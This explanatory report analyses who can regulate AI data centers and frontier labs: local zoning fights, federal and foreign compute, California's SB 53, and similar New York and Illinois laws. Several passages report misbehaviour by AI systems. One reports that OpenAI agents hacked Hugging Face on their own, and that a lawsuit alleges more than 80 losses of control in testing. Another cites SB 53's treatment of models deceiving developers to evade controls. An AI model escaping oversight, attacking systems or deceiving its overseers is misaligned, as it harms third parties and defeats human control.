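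Pennsylvania's townships can refuse projects that the governor supports. Governor Josh Shapiro promoted a 1,300-acre campus in Hazle Township when he announced a program to speed up state permits. The township's supervisors unanimously rejected the campus in November 2025, in front of more than 100 residents, and the developer appealed to a court.

Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to rescue data centers, because they are so unpopular. Polling in Pennsylvania supports this argument, since only 34% of respondents in late 2025 supported building data centers in or near their community. West Virginia passed its ban before the local votes of 2026, and a similar bill might be harder to pass elsewhere now.

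### The university in Ypsilanti Township

The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. The university doesn't need the township's approval, as a private developer would, because public universities in Michigan are exempt from local zoning. It also pays no property tax, according to the township's *Data Center Information*. Michigan courts generally decide whether a state body must obey local zoning by looking at what the legislature intended. The university is unusually independent because the state constitution puts it under a board of regents whom voters elect statewide.

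In August 2026 the university chose a 144-acre site beside the Huron River and a public park. It gave the land's preferable zoning as one reason, although the zoning does not bind the university (Michigan Public, 2026). The university says its work with Los Alamos will include only "computational modeling for nuclear stewardship," but in January a Los Alamos official told the student newspaper that the center would do nuclear weapons research, according to an earlier Michigan Public report (2026).

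Local officials can't refuse the building, so they have tried to withhold the water and electrical infrastructure it needs. In April the area's water utility adopted a 12-month ban on supplying data centers after the township, citing limited capacity, asked for a pause. The ban covers the university's project, according to Planet Detroit (2026), and also affects a private data center planned in neighboring Augusta Township. Ypsilanti Township also adopted a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, which 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* describes as a delaying tactic.

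These measures are temporary, and a resolution that the township's board passed unanimously against any Los Alamos nuclear research facility in the township could weaken them. The university could cite it to argue that the township cares more about nuclear weapons policy than about pipes and power lines, and that kind of motive counted against Oakland. A real water shortage would be a much safer reason for the measures. Even if the township stopped the project, the effect on frontier AI would probably be slight, because the university describes the center as a place for scientific and national security research, not for training commercial models.

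### Box Elder County and a state authority

The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body, had a central role in the 40,000-acre Stratos data center project in Box Elder County, Utah, so the county's vote for the project was not an ordinary zoning decision. Utah created MIDA in 2007 to support development near military bases. Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026) explains that Stratos goes through MIDA's review system.

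Knox and Cabrera (2026) report in *5 things to know about MIDA* that the governor's economic development office referred the project to MIDA in January. MIDA's board approved the project area on April 24, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*. The land is private and lies outside any city, so county zoning would ordinarily apply.

The county still had to consent. KSL's *Cox backs Box Elder County data center proposal* reports that the commissioners first postponed their vote because they were annoyed that nobody had kept them informed. They approved an agreement with MIDA on May 4, ten days after MIDA voted. Governor Spencer Cox had supported the project partly for national security reasons.

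Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* argues that MIDA's involvement deprives the county of its usual role as a regulator with a zoning veto. That is a fair criticism of the process, but the commissioners could have vetoed the project at the start and chose not to. Their best chance to demand conditions was before they signed. In July, The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is 'full steam ahead'* (2026) reported that MIDA had paused and was waiting for permit requests while the developer continued designing.

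### Federal land and federal overrides

The federal government has stronger immunity from local control than any university. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states cannot tax or obstruct federal operations unless Congress allows it. Counties get their powers from the states, so a county cannot apply its zoning code to a data center that a federal agency builds for its own work. Congress tells agencies to consider local zoning when they build, but a county cannot sue if they ignore it.

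Agencies have begun to offer federal land to AI developers. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land on five bases that October.

A company that rents federal land does not automatically share the government's immunity from state regulation. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly permits the regulation. A data center that simulated weapons for the government would fit that description, but one where a lab trained a model to sell to the public would fit it much less well.

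The Supreme Court has also allowed some state regulation of private business on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), it held that California could require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, although it assumed that federal law displaced the state's land-use planning there. By analogy, a county might be unable to use zoning to keep a lab off a federal site, while the state could still limit pollution from the lab's generators. In 1958, the Court held that Detroit could tax a company for using federal property. Much would depend on the lease and the history of the site, because Congress has exclusive power over some older federal land.

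On private land, the federal government would need a law that overrides local refusals. Bracewell (2026), a law and lobbying firm, suggests that the government could try to override them, as in past disputes over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. Congress gave federal regulators the power to approve interstate pipelines, and companies with that approval can take land against the owner's wishes. But Congress has not given any agency a comparable power over data centers. The White House's December 2025 order on state AI laws excluded data center rules from the preemption it proposed.

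### British ministers and local refusals

When a council in England refuses a project, the developer can appeal, and the national minister responsible for planning can take over the appeal and decide it personally. No American federal official has this power over a county board.

Angela Rayner used this power in 2025 to approve a data center at Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire, and another at Iver, Buckinghamshire, after the local councils had refused them. Both sites were in the green belt, the protected countryside around London. Each data center would draw a little under 100 megawatts, far less than the largest American training campuses.

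Opponents can challenge a minister's decision in the High Court, but they must show a legal error, and the court will not decide whether the council was right about the site. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the Iver approval because the government had not required a full environmental assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded its mistake and accepted that the court should cancel the permission. A minister could still approve the project after a proper assessment, so such a lawsuit delays the project but does not restore the locality's veto.

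### Computing power under foreign governments

Gulf governments are building enough computing power to matter to frontier labs. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and Oracle. The country's national security adviser chairs G42, the company building the campus. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which plans to supply computing power to xAI and others. Residents of these countries cannot vote out their rulers, and American voters have no local government there to petition.

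China's government directs much of the country's computing power through planning and subsidies. In 2022 it designated eight regional hubs for data centers, several of them in the interior, where energy is cheaper. In 2025 it told new data centers with state funding to use Chinese chips, Reuters reported. Provinces and cities compete for these projects by offering cheap electricity, but their officials answer to the Communist Party, not to local voters.

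A host government that depends on foreign companies can still have incomplete control. In the dataset of Richardson and colleagues, American companies operated 27% of the projects that sources linked to AI, but 56% by value. Washington may claim jurisdiction over these companies even abroad. Companies from the host country operated only 19% of the AI-linked projects by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of all the projects by value, though the researchers think the true share is higher.

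These figures are rough because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf announcements. The federal government can also limit foreign data centers by refusing to authorize chip sales to them, and no county has a comparable power. In November 2025, it authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

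Foreign ownership matters much less when the data center is in an American county. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, backs OpenAI's Stargate project, whose American campuses need local permits like any others. Foreign governments also generally lose their immunity from American lawsuits when they engage in commercial activity.

### New York and Maine

A higher government can use the same authority to restrict data centers. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the state's environmental department to hold certain permit applications for data centers above 50 megawatts while another agency studies their effects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order does not apply to applications the department had already found complete, or to permits that local governments issue. A town can therefore still approve a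 large data center, but the project must wait if it also needs one of the paused state permits.

The order could affect more computing power than any single town's refusal. As of May, developers had asked to connect data centers needing nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid, equal to about 40% of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025. But developers often file speculative requests, so they would have built much less than that. The order also exempts research facilities, including Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state supports.

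It is unclear how long the pause will last. Phillips Lytle (2026), another law firm, notes that the governor's press release mentioned up to a year, but the order itself has no deadline. State legislators had passed a broader bill in June, with some rules for data centers as small as 1 megawatt. In early December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that a bill with strict rules was still on its way to the governor.

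Maine's governor, Janet Mills, supported a temporary statewide halt to new data centers but vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for the town of Jay. Jay had lost a paper mill that accounted for about 22% of its tax base, and had worked for two years on a $550 million data center to replace it. The Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* says the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to support the project. The moratorium would have overruled Jay's choice, as West Virginia's ban overrules towns that oppose data centers. On the day of the veto, Mills also signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

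By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators in other states reluctant to follow New York in doing the same.

### The powers that remain

How useful water is as a tool depends on who controls the supply. Ypsilanti's utility could adopt a ban because state law did not clearly require it to serve the university at once. In West Virginia, utilities must contract with certified data centers at rates based on the cost of service, so a similar ban there would probably fail.

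Control over roads gives a locality less power, but it can matter during construction. Pennsylvania's townships can set weight limits on their roads and make companies with heavier trucks pay for the damage. A township can't set a limit just to keep one project out, and a developer with a site on a state highway may not need the township's roads. West Virginia's counties have almost no roads of their own, and the ban lets the state's transportation department build what a certified data center needs.

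A locality can bargain most effectively while a developer still needs its approval. Box Elder's commissioners had that advantage for ten days. New York's order may help towns make better use of this advantage, because it directs the state's development agency to write a guide for negotiating local hiring, infrastructure and community funds. A town without a veto can still ask for these things, but the developer has less reason to agree.

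Lawsuits work best against mistakes in procedure, as at Iver, and they can delay a project long enough for politics to change. The last resort is to change the higher government. Ypsilanti Township's residents can vote for the regents who control the university, but they make up only about half of one percent of Michigan's population, so they need allies elsewhere in the state.

Members of Congress can also respond to local anger. In June 2026 Rob Bresnahan, a Republican from northeastern Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to limit developers' power to sue over local decisions on data centers. His office's *Rep. Bresnahan introduces bill to give local municipalities power* (2026) describes the bill as protecting small boroughs and townships from billion-dollar corporations. Such a law might have helped Saline Township, which settled largely because it feared losing in court.

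## How far does California's frontier AI law reach?

SB 53 covers the largest AI labs wherever they are based, but it mostly requires them to publish information, report dangers and keep promises they wrote themselves. California cannot use it to refuse a lab permission to train a model. If a lab moved to Texas, the state could still apply much of the law to the products the lab sold to Californians. It would have more trouble applying it to models the lab trained and used in Texas without releasing them.

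### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind common in 2024, running at 40% of top speed, would reach that threshold in about a month. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

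A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

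Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

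Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is the duty closest to development because it covers models the public has never seen.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially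 increased.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to their firing, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. An engineer who builds models but has no responsibility for safety incidents must rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

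Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on research computing about every 27 minutes on average.

The law does not require labs to get a license or, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, to be able to shut down their models. It also gives no official the power to stop a training run. Because it does not mandate independent audits, state officials depend heavily on what the labs and their employees tell them.

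### The suit against OpenAI

California's biggest enforcement action against a lab since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 relies on older laws. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and the company said they had acted on their own. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

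Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

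Under SB 53, a lab may not have to report a hack like this one if it injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, even though an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company has plainly escaped control. Bonta therefore had to ask for the information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

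Bonta wants money and a court order that would make OpenAI stop the risky activities. If he wins the order, California will gain through a lawsuit some of the power over development that its legislature left out of SB 53. That power would be narrower than licensing and slower to use, because the state would have to prove its case against one lab at a time, usually after something had gone wrong.

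Cities might be able to use the same approach. California lets city attorneys and county lawyers sue over a public nuisance in their own territory on behalf of the state's people. Ten cities and counties, including San Francisco, used that power against lead paint makers and settled for $305 million in 2019. SB 53 bars certain local laws, but a city does not need to pass a law to sue under state law. San Francisco would have to show that a nuisance existed in the city, which would be difficult if the agents caused the damage elsewhere.

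### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, as Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 uses nearly the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging among the states, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see a growing patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The common-model view better describes what labs must disclose, but the deadlines, penalties and extra duties differ.

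| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

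The audit is the biggest addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor that has no financial interest in it, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. Auditors check whether the developer has met the act's transparency requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

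Registration is the closest any of the three states comes to licensing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement about its owners, offices and contacts and pays its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. Neither state assesses the model's safety before accepting the filing. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, a trivial amount for a large lab.

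### If a lab moved to Texas

Suppose a lab moves its headquarters, staff and servers from San Francisco to Austin but still serves customers in California. None of the three laws bases a lab's duties on where its headquarters is or how much it sells in the state. The $500 million revenue threshold counts revenue from anywhere.

California's SB 53 has no geographical limit, so a Texas lab meets its definitions if it has trained a large enough model and earned enough money. The New York act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but it would cover the Texas lab if New Yorkers could use its model. Illinois ties its registration duty to activity in the state in the same way, but the wording of its audit and reporting duties has no such limit.

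A California judge would probably not apply the law quite that broadly. The state's courts presume that a law does not cover conduct entirely outside California unless legislators clearly intended it to. Releasing a model to Californians does not take place entirely outside the state, so the lab would probably still have to publish its framework and its release reports, disclose incidents involving the models it offers in California, and avoid misleading Californians about the risks.

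California would have a weaker case for demanding risk summaries for a model that the lab used only in Austin. It would also struggle to protect a whistleblower who had never worked in the state. The move would therefore free the lab from California's rules mostly in its internal work, where new capabilities first appear. New York's act would cover an unreleased model only if some of its development or operation took place in New York.

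The move would also generally limit California's courts to lawsuits connected with the lab's business in the state. They could still hear a case about false safety claims made to Californian customers, because the US Supreme Court held in *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021) that a company which systematically serves a state's market can face related lawsuits there. A failure to report on an internal model might fall outside their jurisdiction.

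Florida's attorney general has already tested whether a state can sue a lab because of its users. According to Barmann, Florida sued California-based OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

To escape California's rules more fully, the Texas lab would have to stop serving Californians. Suppose it earns $30 billion a year, 60% of it in the United States, and that California supplies 12% of the American revenue, matching its approximate share of the country's population. Withdrawal would cost the lab about $2.2 billion a year. SB 53 costs a lab far less, so it would have no financial reason to withdraw.

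### How one state's rule can spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after the state's rules on car exhaust. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met California's stricter limits. Companies that had already paid to comply had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level and let the state set stricter ones.

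Anu Bradford, a law professor, described the conditions for a similar "Brussels effect," by which European Union rules change how companies behave around the world. The regulator needs a large market, the expertise and authority to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for that market.

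California meets some of these conditions better than others. It has about 39 million people and an economy larger than those of most countries, and its consumers won't leave because of an AI law. But its emergency office is new to this work, and SB 53 mostly requires labs to do what they already do. That requirement is useful if a lab later wants to stop, but the California effect cannot spread a stricter rule than California has passed.

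How easily a lab can offer different versions depends on the rule. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought that parts of the EU's planned AI law were likely to spread, especially through large American technology companies selling products that the EU classed as high-risk. A company has more reason to build to one standard if compliance requires changes early in development, because it would otherwise have to make and maintain two versions from that point on. A lab could show a warning required by California only to Californians, but it would be unlikely to train a second model for Nevada if California required labs to filter dangerous biology out of their training data.

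A disclosure rule reaches beyond the state even more easily. When a lab posts its framework online to comply with California's law, people in Lagos can read it too. San Francisco's supervisors will likewise be able to read the Illinois audit reports.

Labs can also withhold a product from one place. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. OpenAI restored access after making some changes, which shows it was willing to make some effort to regain a market of about 59 million people.

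California's law has influenced other legislatures more clearly than it has changed the labs. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Two large states have since copied much of it.

### Interstate commerce and the pork case

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. This principle, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

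The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so the cost of larger pens fell on farmers in other states. The farmers argued that a state may not adopt a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule because many state laws affect business elsewhere.

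The farmers also lost on the *Pike* test, but only by 5 votes to 4, and no majority agreed on why. Some justices thought judges had no way to weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty, and others thought the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue.

Supporters of SB 53 can rely on much of this decision. The law treats labs in San Francisco and Austin alike, and many of the companies that bear its costs are Californian. It requires companies to produce documents, which costs less than rebuilding barns. A lab can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest duty among their laws. Supporters also say the law helps prevent catastrophes that could kill Californians, which is easier to defend in court than concern for the welfare of pigs in Iowa.

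Opponents can answer that the pork law applied only to meat sold in California, while SB 53 contains no such limit. The Court did not overrule earlier decisions against laws that directly regulate transactions taking place wholly in other states. If California demanded reports on a model that a Texas lab used only in Texas, the lab could argue that those decisions forbid the demand. Opponents can also point to the cumulative burden if many more states pass their own versions, particularly if the duties conflict.

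New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, which could help the state defend it against such a challenge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 53 is more vulnerable, but the law as a whole is probably not in serious danger. If a court found one application of it unconstitutional, its severability clause would keep the rest in force.

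The pork case also suggests how California could regulate development in other states more firmly. The ban concerned how farmers in Iowa raised their pigs, but California enforced it by controlling sales within its own borders. The legislature could similarly ban companies from selling Californians access to any model whose developer had not passed an independent audit before training it. A lab in Austin would then have to change how it developed the model or lose its Californian customers. The rule would be much more expensive for labs than SB 53, so a court would look harder at its burden on commerce, and labs would have more reason to withdraw. It would still not cover a model that a lab never sold.

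### Attempts to override the states

The federal government could end the argument by preempting the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order for that purpose in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk and called for proposals for a national law.

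An executive order does not itself repeal a state law. Congress can preempt a state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so only if Congress has authorized it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) takes this position and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order can still influence states that fear losing money or paying for a long lawsuit.

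The main court test has involved Colorado's AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. That law mostly covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A ruling on it would not settle whether a state can require safety reports from frontier labs, unless the judges adopted a very broad view of interstate commerce.

Congress is the more serious threat to SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would apply to laws related to AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*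 (2026)), which describes SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois almost exactly. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, and in November Trahan proposed a revision that would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. Under it, Illinois could keep its audits and California could adopt stricter rules. Trahan's other proposal would suspend the states' frontier laws for three years, during which labs may release several generations of models.

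By mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although Barmann notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. SB 53 therefore remains in force. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reports.

Bonta's suit might survive even if Congress preempted SB 53, because the laws against public nuisance and unfair competition apply to every business, not specifically to AI developers. That would depend on how Congress worded the preemption, and a lab would surely argue that ordering it to change its testing amounts to regulating AI development.

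### Is California local?

Each of California's 40 state senators represents nearly a million people, more than a member of the US House of Representatives does, while a San Francisco supervisor represents about 75,000. A resident who wants to question the person who wrote the rules for a nearby lab will find it much easier to get a meeting if that person is a supervisor rather than a state senator.

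In *Size and Democracy* (1973), the political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte argued that citizens can control a small government more directly, but a large government can deal with more of the problems they care about. They concluded that no single size is best for both purposes. A San Francisco voter has about a fiftieth as much influence over SB 53 as over a city ordinance, but the state has lawyers who can litigate against OpenAI.

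Californians exercise democratic control over the AI labs based there through the legislators and attorney general they elect. This is good evidence against the claim that only national governments can regulate frontier AI, though it is poor evidence that cities and counties can.

Much of the state's influence also comes from its large market, which most localities lack. New York City may be an exception. It has about 8.5 million people, more than most states, and a lab would hesitate to cut off its banks and media companies. A New York ordinance that set conditions on selling AI services in the city could influence a lab in San Francisco, if it survived legal challenges over state preemption and interstate commerce.

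San Francisco's voters had an unusual advantage in Sacramento because Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, represented the city in the state senate and had earlier served on its Board of Supervisors. Californians can also change the law without the legislature, by passing an initiative statute. An initiative needed about 547,000 valid signatures to qualify for the 2026 ballot, and such a measure could restore the audits, raise the penalties or give cities back the power to regulate catastrophic risk.
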